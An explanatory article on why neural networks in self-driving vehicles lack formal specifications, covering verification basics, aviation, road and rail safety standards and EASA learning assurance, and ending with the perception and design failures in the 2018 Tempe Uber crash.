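# Why neural networks in autonomous vehicles lack formal specifications and verification, and what this costs deployment

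## What is a formal specification, and where do neural networks sit in a self-driving vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or bus whose hardware and software drive it, on some or all roads, without human supervision. Its computers use data from cameras, usually radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) to work out what surrounds the vehicle and how it should steer, accelerate and brake. Neural networks do much of this work. They are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote.

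In some other fields where a software error can kill, such as railway control, engineers write a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the software must do, and then prove that the software meets it. Nobody has managed this for the neural networks that self-driving cars depend on.

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of required behaviour. For a neural network it has a standard form, which Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write as an implication:

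x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the network, treated as a mathematical function, and x is an input to it. X is the set of inputs the specification covers, and Y is the set of outputs it allows. The network satisfies the specification if f(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A single counterexample, an x in X whose output falls outside Y, shows that it does not. One pair of sets rarely covers everything people want from a network, so *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius et al., 2021) defines a specification as a collection of such pairs, all of which the network has to satisfy.

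Several neighbouring words need keeping apart. A requirement is what people want, in ordinary language: the car must not run into things. The specification is an attempt to put the requirement into mathematics. Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs, and since a network's input space is, as Liu and colleagues put it, effectively infinite, no amount of testing reaches every input. Formal verification is a proof by computation that the system meets its specification on all the inputs covered, including those that nobody tried. Validation asks whether a system that meets its specification is what people needed in the first place. No proof can settle that, because one side of the comparison is not mathematics. (Machine-learning engineers also say "validation" when they score a network on examples held back from training. In the vocabulary used here that is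 testing.)

A verifier is a program that attempts these proofs. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" instead.

### Braking by distance and braking by camera

A function that decides whether to brake for an obstacle ahead might take two inputs, the distance d to the obstacle in metres and the car's speed v in metres per second. A car that slows at a steady 6 m/s² needs v²/(2·6) metres to stop, which is 18.75 m at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The one-line specification is that the output is "brake" whenever d is below v²/(2·6). X is a region simple enough to draw on graph paper, and Y contains only "brake".

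This line ignores the delay before the brakes take hold, and 6 m/s² is optimistic on a wet road. A function that always brakes also satisfies it, so a usable specification would need a second pair of sets to forbid braking on an empty road. But engineers can raise, debate and fix these problems because the specification is written down.

If the function receives a 640 by 480 colour image instead of d, its input is 921,600 numbers, three for each pixel. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images is more than two million digits long. Y is unchanged, but X is now the set of images in which an obstacle is closer than 18.75 m, and no one can say which combinations of the 921,600 numbers those are. Neither "obstacle" nor "pedestrian" has a definition in pixels. A grey van at dusk and a child's bicycle in full sun are both obstacles, but their images may have no pixel values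 in common.

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, make the same point about a single camera, whose images can have millions of dimensions. They propose reasoning about higher-level features instead, such as the positions of objects, which amounts to going back to d and v. This helps a good deal with the steps after the positions are known, but the step from image to position still has no specification.

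A neural network can have a formal specification, at least a partial one. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, consists of 45 small networks that each take five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Researchers have written ten formal properties for these networks. One, used by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, requires roughly that if the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flying at most 60 feet per second, while one's own is flying at least 1,145 feet per second, the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500. Researchers could write this property because all five inputs are physical quantities. The ten properties are still far from a full definition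 of good collision avoidance, since each covers only part of the input space or one kind of mistake.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to each sum. The results become the input to the next layer. The most common function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

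Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to read. A network with three ReLU units and weights of 1, −1 and 0 computes the larger of two numbers a and b:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

A reader can confirm by hand that this is right for all a and b. Bollig then keeps the structure and changes the weights to values like 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. The new network returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute something close to the maximum, but, as Bollig remarks, it is less clear exactly what. This network has only nine weights and a handful of constants, while networks in practical use can have millions.

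Training sets those millions of weights automatically. It starts from more or less arbitrary values, runs the network on examples with known right answers, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, over and over. The examples thus take the place of a specification. They are the only statement of what the network should do, and they form a finite list of cases with no rule for the inputs in between. Bollig points out that this is not an oversight, because if people could write down when a picture shows a dog, they would probably not need a network to recognise one.

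### Modular and end-to-end vehicles

How much of the car lacks a formal specification depends on which parts use neural networks. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes both the older design, which splits driving into a chain of modules, and its successor. In the older design, perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and marks the area where the vehicle can drive. Prediction forecasts where each object will move over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

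The modules pass each other boxes around objects and projected paths, which engineers can read. After a bad stop, an engineer can therefore check whether perception missed the cyclist or the planner had the cyclist's position and braked late. A planner in this design receives distances and speeds, like the first of the two braking functions, so people can write specifications for it. The camera problem is confined to perception, where neural networks dominate. Fremont and colleagues note that networks are also used to predict what other road users will do. Planning may be hand-written, learned or a mixture, and the choice affects assurance. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, describes rule-based components as often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned ones as typically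 easier to scale up.

The interfaces that make the chain easy to understand are also a weakness. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. End-to-end designs address this problem by training the whole system towards the final driving behaviour. Strictly, an end-to-end network is a single network that maps sensor data directly to a planned path or driving commands.

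Only the input and output of such a network can be inspected. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) counts this lack of interpretability among the significant challenges of the design, and *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) links it to concerns about debugging, verification and safety guarantees. In the specification, X is now a set of camera recordings and Y is a set of acceptable paths. The braking rule can't be applied because it refers to d, and no d appears between X and Y.

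Developers use the term "end-to-end" loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* calls it overloaded, since many systems described this way keep separate parts for perception, prediction and planning and merely train them together. These hybrids can still show engineers boxes and forecasts. But the planned path may not follow from those boxes, because the planning part may also use learned internal numbers that the display leaves out.

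### Operating conditions and levels of automation

Developers design a vehicle to operate only within its operational design domain, a set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. For a driverless taxi, the domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow. Fremont and colleagues stress that verification can guarantee safety only within this domain, so the vehicle also needs a monitor that detects when it is about to leave it. Limiting the domain narrows the specification problem but doesn't solve it, because "no snow" is a condition on the world, and translating it into a condition on 921,600 pixel values is as hard as it was for the obstacle.

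SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the standard terms for how much of the driving a system does. The table lists the level names from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and paraphrases the short descriptions as reworded in the September 2026 edition.

| Level | Name (2021) | Division of work (after the 2026 wording) |
|---|---|---|
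| 0 | No driving automation | The human does all the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The system supports steering or speed; the driver supervises continually |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system supports steering and speed; the driver supervises continually |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; a human must drive after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
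| 4 | High driving automation | The system drives under defined conditions; safety does not depend on a human taking over |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system drives wherever and whenever a human could |

In SAE's vocabulary, an automated driving system means Levels 3 to 5. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for an instant and does not drive on a sustained basis. SAE also states that the document is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, so reaching Level 4 does not make a system safe. At Level 2, a driver who is supposed to be watching the road can catch a wrong output from a perception network, but at Level 4 only other parts of the machine can.

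### Where proof already works

Engineers have long used formal proof on ordinary software. At Matra Transport, they used the B method to develop the safety-critical part of the control software for Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with driverless trains. They began with a mathematical model of what the software had to guarantee, refined it step by step into code, and proved at each step that the more detailed version kept the guarantees of the one before. Such software works with train positions, speeds and stretches of occupied track, which are quantities much like d and v.

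An example from computing is CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria. They proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the translated program behaves only in ways the source program permits. They could specify this because the meaning of both languages can be defined exactly. The specification doesn't rule out mistakes in the source program, which CompCert will translate faithfully. In hardware, Fremont and colleagues write that tools for building circuits from specifications and checking that the two are equivalent have had a big impact on digital design.

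A trained network is also a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, so Bollig considers it open to formal verification in principle. There are two separate obstacles, and one is that there is no full specification of what the network should do. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) divides such a specification into the set of inputs that can really occur and the true answer for each, which the network is meant to approximate. It notes that in general nobody can compute or represent either part directly.

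The other is the missing means of proof, which remains a problem even when the property is easy to state. A robustness property, for instance, can start from one photograph that a person has labelled "stop sign". X is then all pictures that differ from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y is the outputs in which "stop sign" still scores highest. This states the property precisely for a network of any size. Proving such properties is NP-hard (the running time of every known method can increase enormously as the network grows), and Bauer-Marquart and colleagues judged in 2021 that the exact methods suited only relatively small networks. A faster verifier would help with the stop sign but not with the obstacle at 18.75 m, because there is still no definition of X for that case.

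## Which requirements of road, aviation and rail safety standards can a neural network not meet?

Safety standards for software require a chain of evidence that lets a reviewer trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to the test that checks it. They rarely require a mathematical proof. A perception network breaks the chain of evidence in several places, and most of these breaks would exist even if no one asked for a proof.

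How strict the chain must be depends on the component's integrity level, the grade of rigour a standard assigns according to the harm the component's failure could cause. Civil aviation uses levels A to E, where A is for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft and E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Road vehicles use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) A to D, which run in the opposite order, with D the most demanding. Rail and general industry use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

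### The chain from requirement to test

DO-178C, the standard that US and European aviation authorities accept for airborne software, sets out the chain from requirements to code and tests most explicitly. Engineers write high-level requirements, refine them into low-level ones, write source code from those, and test the code against both levels. At every step they record which item came from which. DO-178C defines a low-level requirement as one that a programmer can turn into code without further information. This definition is a bigger obstacle for neural networks than any clause about mathematics.

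The braking function that receives a distance d and a speed v is easy to take through the chain from requirements to tests. The high-level requirement is that the car brakes when it could not otherwise stop before an obstacle. The low-level requirement is to output "brake" exactly when d is below v²/12. The code is a single comparison, and the tests cover both sides of the boundary. At 15 m/s, the function must brake at 18.7 m and must not brake at 18.8 m.

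Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests execute. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. The main use of coverage is to find code that no requirement calls for. The tests come from the requirements, so if no test reaches a line, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

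Now suppose the component is a perception network with the requirement "report the position of every pedestrian within 40 metres". This requirement is no harder to write than the previous one, but it cannot be refined, because a low-level requirement would have to define a pedestrian in pixels. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer say the intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training, not from written requirements. All three work for aerospace companies that want to certify such systems, so they have no motive to exaggerate the difficulty. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) also concedes that a flow-down of requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves.

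The standards also require developers to trace each requirement to its implementation. A reviewer of the braking function can point to the comparison and name the requirement it implements. In a network with ten million weights, no weight is specific to pedestrians, because the same weight also affects the scores for litter bins and lamp posts. Retraining on a few thousand extra images may change nearly all the weights.

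A neural network's source code is a fairly short program that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU. Engineers can specify, review and trace it just as DO-178C prescribes, but this can give a false impression of order. The traceability doesn't extend to the weights, which are stored in a separate data file and determine the behaviour that matters. The same program would read handwritten digits if someone loaded a different file of weights.

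Structural coverage is then no longer a meaningful measure of how thoroughly the software has been tested. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Writing the ReLU as a decision with two outcomes doesn't help, because one image produces thousands of positive and negative sums and so triggers both outcomes. A network that never detects a pedestrian would also score 100%. Because every line has been executed, coverage also can't reveal unwanted functions.

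Installing a trained network creates a smaller problem. Developers train networks on powerful computers, with tools that may not suit safety-critical equipment, then transfer them to less powerful onboard processors, where the arithmetic can differ slightly. Engineers can check for differences by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

The aviation industry documented these problems early. SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, jointly produced a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviewed whether the existing standards were compatible with machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation on the standard meant to fill the gap, states that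 the old approach assumes that engineers work from knowledge they can write down, that people design the software so that other people can audit it, and that the source code traces back to functional requirements.

Camera input makes these problems worse, but they also arise without it. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built a system that identifies which coloured LED is plugged into an aircraft computer. Its inputs are currents and voltages, the researchers had laboratory reference curves for every LED, and a requirement such as "accurately identify each known LED colour" has a fairly clear meaning. Even so, a wrong identification could feed power to a device that is not an LED and start a fire, which the researchers classed as catastrophic. They met key objectives of EASA's guidance but concluded that current aerospace standards do not apply directly to machine learning,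 because a model's behaviour is specified by data, its outputs are uncertain and inspecting its internals reveals little.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The first edition appeared in 2011 and the second in 2018, and a third is in preparation. To find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of a function, engineers rate how severe the injuries from a failure could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver or others could still avert the harm. Without a driver, the last rating will usually be the worst possible, which moves many functions of a driverless car towards ASIL D, the strictest level.

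ISO 26262 lists software methods in tables and grades each by ASIL as highly recommended, recommended or neither. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined where machine learning conflicts with these and other requirements. They found that the standard assumes a component is fully specified and that engineers can check each refinement against the level above, which may be impossible for a function such as recognising pedestrians. Many of the listed methods also assume that a programmer wrote the code as a sequence of instructions. End-to-end networks conflicted most with the standard, because it relies on dividing a system into a stable hierarchy of parts. The paper proposed, among other things, that the tables state each method's purpose so that other techniques could qualify, and it did not conclude that carmakers must do without machine learning. The analysis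 is now dated, because two later documents address much of what it found missing.

Neural networks also conflict with the basic premise of ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a memory error or a programming mistake. When a network overlooks a pedestrian in low sun, the hardware may be working perfectly and every line of code may do what its author intended. It is hard to say what has malfunctioned, because the network has no detailed design to depart from.

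ISO 21448 (2022), "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, either because a component performs less well than the situation demands or because the specification is insufficient. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a pedestrian carrying a large box, then improve the function or restrict its use, and test again. This should reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, though developers can offer only indirect evidence from testing for the unknown ones. ISO 21448 therefore treats an incomplete specification as a source of hazards to search for, not as a reason to disqualify the component. This is realistic, but it leaves developers to decide when they have searched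 enough, and to set and defend their own criteria for acceptable remaining risk.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard and has a limited life. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive requirements for the AI component from the vehicle's safety requirements, describe the input space in which they hold, and derive requirements for the data. Developers must then test the component, analyse its possible errors, monitor it in service and collect the results in an assurance argument. The specification of a pedestrian detector could be a set of measurable targets, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians for given distances and light conditions, together with rules for the dataset used to measure them. This is a specification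 in the everyday sense, but it sets no requirement for any individual image, so a detector can meet it and still miss the pedestrian in front of the car.

UL 4600 (2020), an American standard for the safety of autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its stated use. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address, but it does not prescribe a design method or a passing score. A network can therefore lack low-level requirements without violating any clause, but assessors must decide whether the safety argument is good enough without a fixed threshold.

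None of these road standards bars neural networks from any integrity level. ISO 26262 also allows engineers to split an ASIL D requirement between two independent elements, for instance at ASIL B each, so a network need not meet the highest level alone. But two networks trained on the same images may not be independent, since both may fail to detect the same kind of pedestrian. This is one reason to pair a network with conventional software that guards against its errors.

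### Learning assurance, step by step

Aviation has gone furthest in designing a replacement for the requirements that neural networks cannot meet. EASA proposed "learning assurance" and argued, in a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), that the assurance effort should shift to the correctness and completeness of the data and to the learning process. The main difficulty, according to the same passage, is guaranteeing that training on a sample carries over to data the network has never seen.

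EASA sets out the steps in the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024. They can be illustrated with a hypothetical network that finds the runway in a camera image and shows it to the pilot during approach.

1. The developers describe who will use the system, for what task and under which conditions. These conditions form the operational domain, for example daylight approaches to paved runways in a certain range of visibility.
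2. They write requirements for the network and the processing around it, and define a narrower domain for this component. It adds properties of the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and the blur that vibration causes. (EASA reserves the term "operational design domain" for this component-level description, whereas in the car industry it refers to the whole vehicle, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out.)
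3. They set requirements for the data, covering accuracy, origin, labelling and representativeness. Then they collect and label images and divide them into three sets, for training, for tuning during training and for the final test. In safety-related applications the test set must not share a single data point with the other two.
4. They check that the data cover the component's domain. One method is to divide each parameter into ranges, which cuts the domain into boxes, and to count the images in each box.
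5. They choose an architecture, train the network and estimate how far its performance will carry over to unseen data.
6. They measure the trained network on the test set and examine its stability under small changes to the input.
7. They convert the network to the form that will run on the aircraft, show that the conversion has not degraded it, and test it again. From then on the weights stay fixed.
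8. They verify the component against its requirements, and the whole system by conventional methods.

Engineers have long drawn development as a V, with requirements descending on one side and tests ascending on the other. For neural networks, EASA draws it as a W, because the data and learning steps add a second V.

Traceability is still possible, but in a different form. A reviewer can trace a given set of weights to a training run, the run to a dataset, and the dataset to the declared domain, but can't trace a particular output to a reason.

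The box-counting in step 4 leaves much of the specification problem unsolved. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 9,765,625 boxes, most of which will be empty in any realistic dataset. A more serious problem is that the boxes divide up conditions rather than images, so two pictures can agree on altitude, visibility, brightness and blur while everything on the ground differs. EASA writes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". It relies on subject-matter experts to review the definition of the domain, and on case-by-case assessment with extensive expert judgement to determine whether the data are complete. Developers therefore still lack the set X from the formal specification, and have only a sample and a description of the circumstances in which members of X arise.

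Bezzecchi and colleagues report that one of EASA's objectives calls for quantifiable bounds on performance with unseen data. The simplest such bound uses only the test set. If a network makes no errors on n independent test images, then with 99% confidence its true error rate is below about 4.6/n, provided that future images come from the same source as the test images. For 100,000 test images, the bound is 4.6 in 100,000. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour, so a network that passed this test without error could still get more than one image wrong per hour on average. This figure doesn't translate directly into accidents, because a single wrong image may do no harm and successive images are far from independent. Still, even a dataset that is expensive to collect can leave the bound far above the failure rates that aviation demands, which are around one in a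 billion flight hours for catastrophic failures.

### What aviation authorities admit so far

SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 and are turning learning assurance into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to their 2025 presentation, the first SAE ballot on the draft ended that April with about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. It missed that date, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

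The first edition will cover only networks that engineers train on labelled data before installation and that don't keep learning in service. It will also go no higher than level C, so developers can't use it for functions that the safety assessment puts at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that there is no agreement yet on guidance for these two levels. An aircraft function whose failure could kill even a few of the people on board would normally be at one of them. If road authorities used aviation's scale, a network that detects pedestrians for a driverless car would presumably fall outside the standard for the same reason.

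Formal methods have a modest place in aviation standards and guidance for machine learning. SAE and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, EASA's guidance includes formal analysis of networks among several emerging techniques that might become acceptable evidence.

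Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the same position from EASA, which will initially accept no learned component at level A or B because operating experience and accepted assurance techniques are lacking. Developers also may not claim a lower level just because the network is part of a larger system. EASA expects to revisit these limits as the techniques improve.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper covered systems that assist a human or share tasks with one who can override them. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. The concept papers are guidance, and the binding rules are being developed separately. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base that rulemaking on Issue 02. EASA's first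 proposal, issued in November 2025, contains general specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for individual fields of aviation.

Developers who want to start now have little guidance. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center wrote in February 2026 that no certification process was available for AI-based systems in aviation, and that EASA states objectives without specifying the tools or processes for reaching them.

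The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead. Its best-known case is a function by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the FAA and the company agreed on a method for showing compliance. The stakes are low because the function is rated level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The network is also a compact substitute for an existing algorithm that needs much more computation, so engineers can work out the correct output for any input, which nobody can do for a street scene. The same is true of the collision-avoidance networks that Werner and colleagues discuss, which compress large tables of precomputed advice. Networks are easiest to certify when they imitate something already specified, which perception networks do not.

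### Rail and general industry

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard for electronic control systems, and ISO 26262 and the rail standards derive from it. It also grades software techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). Its tables list "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway software, lists a similar entry as not recommended at SIL 1 and above.

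These entries cover only software that uses AI techniques to correct faults while it is running. "Not recommended" means that anyone who uses the technique must justify it. It does not ban it, though people sometimes cite these entries as a ban on AI. The main obstacle for a perception network is the rest of the tables, whose techniques depend on a readable implementation that engineers can compare with a specification. For SIL 3 and 4, EN 50128 also highly recommends formal methods. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, contains no set of techniques that would qualify a trained network for SIL 3 or 4.

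ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI components into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II components need additional methods to achieve the necessary properties, and engineers can identify those methods. No such methods are known for Class III. The report is informative, so it imposes no requirements.

A rail operator can avoid this problem by keeping people off the track. On the driverless Line 14 in Paris, doors along the platform edges do this, so the formally developed software never has to recognise a person. A driverless train on an open main line would have to recognise people, so it would face the same problem as an autonomous car.

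The table compares the sectors.

| Sector | Demanded of hand-written software | In its place for learned components | Still excluded or without a route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | ISO 26262: refined requirements, methods graded by ASIL, structural coverage | ISO 21448: search for triggering conditions; ISO/PAS 8800: data requirements, measured targets, assurance argument | No level closed by rule; each developer defends its own acceptance criteria |
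| Aviation | DO-178C: traced requirements down to code, coverage graded by level | Learning assurance (EASA guidance, draft ED-324); case-by-case agreements with the FAA | Levels A and B; networks that keep learning in service |
| Rail | EN 50128 and EN 50716: graded techniques, with formal methods highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 in EN 50128 | No equivalent of learning assurance | No established route to the upper levels |
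| General industry | IEC 61508: techniques graded by SIL | ISO/IEC TR 5469: informative guidance | Class III components |

### Did these standards ever require a formal specification?

Road, aviation and rail safety standards arguably do not require formal specification or verification. DO-178C accepts requirements in ordinary language, and its supplement DO-333, which lets developers replace some tests with proofs, is optional. ISO 26262 rates formal verification no higher than "recommended", even at ASIL D, and the rail tables give alternatives to formal methods at every level. Most of the certified software in today's aircraft and cars has no formal specification. The standards prescribe a disciplined process and treat following it as evidence that the product is probably sound. On this view, critics who object that a neural network has no formal specification hold it to a rule that ordinary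 software never had to meet, and learning assurance continues the old practice with steps suited to data.

When a requirement contains a vague word, a programmer has to decide what it means and write that decision into the code, where a second person can read it and disagree. Training also settles what "pedestrian" means, but the definition is in the weights, where no reviewer can read it. SAE and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software and is either correct or incorrect. That is hard to apply to a pedestrian detector, because for most possible images nobody has written down what a correct output would be.

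A framework that NASA and the FAA helped develop, the Overarching Properties, makes the disagreement more precise by reducing certification to three properties, which Luettig and colleagues quote. Intent means that the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect. None of these requires mathematical notation. For a perception network, a large independent test set gives some evidence of correctness. Evidence of intent is weaker because it rests on experts' judgement that a dataset and a list of conditions are complete. Innocuity is the hardest to show because engineers can't separate the parts of a network that the requirements call for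 from the rest. When Luettig and colleagues applied the three properties to their LED system, they found several weaknesses in their own safety argument.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a network over what the finished network does. The agency wants requirements and evidence for the deployed system, including its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside the intended domain. Decades of service give some reason to trust that a good process produces good conventional software, but neural networks have no comparable record in safety-critical aviation.

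The authorities don't seem to regard learning assurance as equal to the old assurance chain, since they still don't allow neural networks at levels A and B. A formal specification with a proof might persuade them to do so, and DO-333 is a precedent for giving proofs credit in certification. For a perception network, someone would first have to specify which properties to prove.

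## Why can nobody write down what a perception network must do?

The usual argument that nobody can write a formal specification for a pedestrian detector runs as follows:

1. Nobody can define "pedestrian", "drivable road" or "stop sign" as a condition on pixel values.
2. Nobody can describe the set of images that a car's camera can produce.
3. Engineers use a neural network for the task because they could not write the rule themselves.
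4. The labelled training images therefore take the place of the specification.

Seshia (2021) sums up the problem in the lecture slides *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* with the question "How do you specify 'a car'?" Part of the difficulty would remain no matter how many resources went into it, but part is work that nobody has done yet.

### Which difficulties are matters of principle?

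Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, write that no exact description exists of what a pedestrian looks like, least of all one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. They add that a handmade description would be very tiresome to build and still incomplete. Some of that incompleteness would remain however much effort went into the description, because an image doesn't always settle whether there is a pedestrian ahead. A person 150 metres away may cover a dozen pixels, and a post could produce the same dozen. Any condition on the pixels would then give the same answer for both, and be wrong about one of them. Such cases are rare at 20 metres in daylight, and further images or a lidar reading will usually resolve them.

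"Pedestrian" also has borderline cases, such as someone on a skateboard, in a wheelchair or pushing a bicycle. Developers can settle these in their instructions to the people who label the images, so this part of the problem takes only effort to solve.

Almost all combinations of 921,600 pixel values look like static, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that nobody can describe which ones make sense. The possible images can still be described indirectly, as those that light, lens and sensor produce from possible streets. Computer graphics can already simulate much of this process for a known street. Listing the possible streets is harder because new things keep appearing on them. A carmaker in 2010 would probably not have included rental scooters lying across a cycle lane.

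Specifications are often shorter than programs because they only have to identify a right answer, not produce one. Sorting can be specified in one sentence (the output contains the same items, each at least as large as the one before), while a fast sorting program is longer. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) goes further than the claim that engineers use networks because they could not write the rule. It argues that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly, which is false for software in general.

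For images, however, recognising the right answer means finding the pedestrian. Any condition on pixels that a computer could use to check for a pedestrian would already be a pedestrian detector, though possibly one too slow for a car. Girard-Satabin and colleagues explain that the problem is circular, because stating that a network has detected everyone in an image requires knowing who is in it and where, and anyone who could extract that without mistakes would have solved the original problem.

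Specifying a perception network is circular only if the specification has to be about pixels, because it would then have to be a detector itself. A specification can instead refer to the street: for every possible street, the network's output for an image of that street must list the people visible in it. This specification is short and is not a detector. Using it in a proof requires a mathematical model of streets and cameras, and building one is a very large task but not a circular one.

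The remaining option is to use the training data as the specification. Geng and colleagues call this prevailing practice "data as specification". It became a habit because of the other difficulties, but it is not necessary. Adding more images would still leave gaps between the examples, and the labels can be wrong or doubtful. In MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues found digits with different labels that look alike to both people and the network.

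### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in 2018 shows the difference between a requirement that nobody could have written and one that somebody left out. On the evening of 18 March, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator at the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving software had computed about her.

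| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
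| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The sensors worked. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and its classification of her kept changing. These were perception errors. The classifier was very probably learned, and nobody had a rule, stated in terms of sensor data, that would have ruled them out.

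The other failures came from the design. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, and it could not predict that such a person would cross unless the classifier continuously labelled them a pedestrian. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second without alerting the operator, because the developers worried about false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard to soften a collision it could no longer avoid, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

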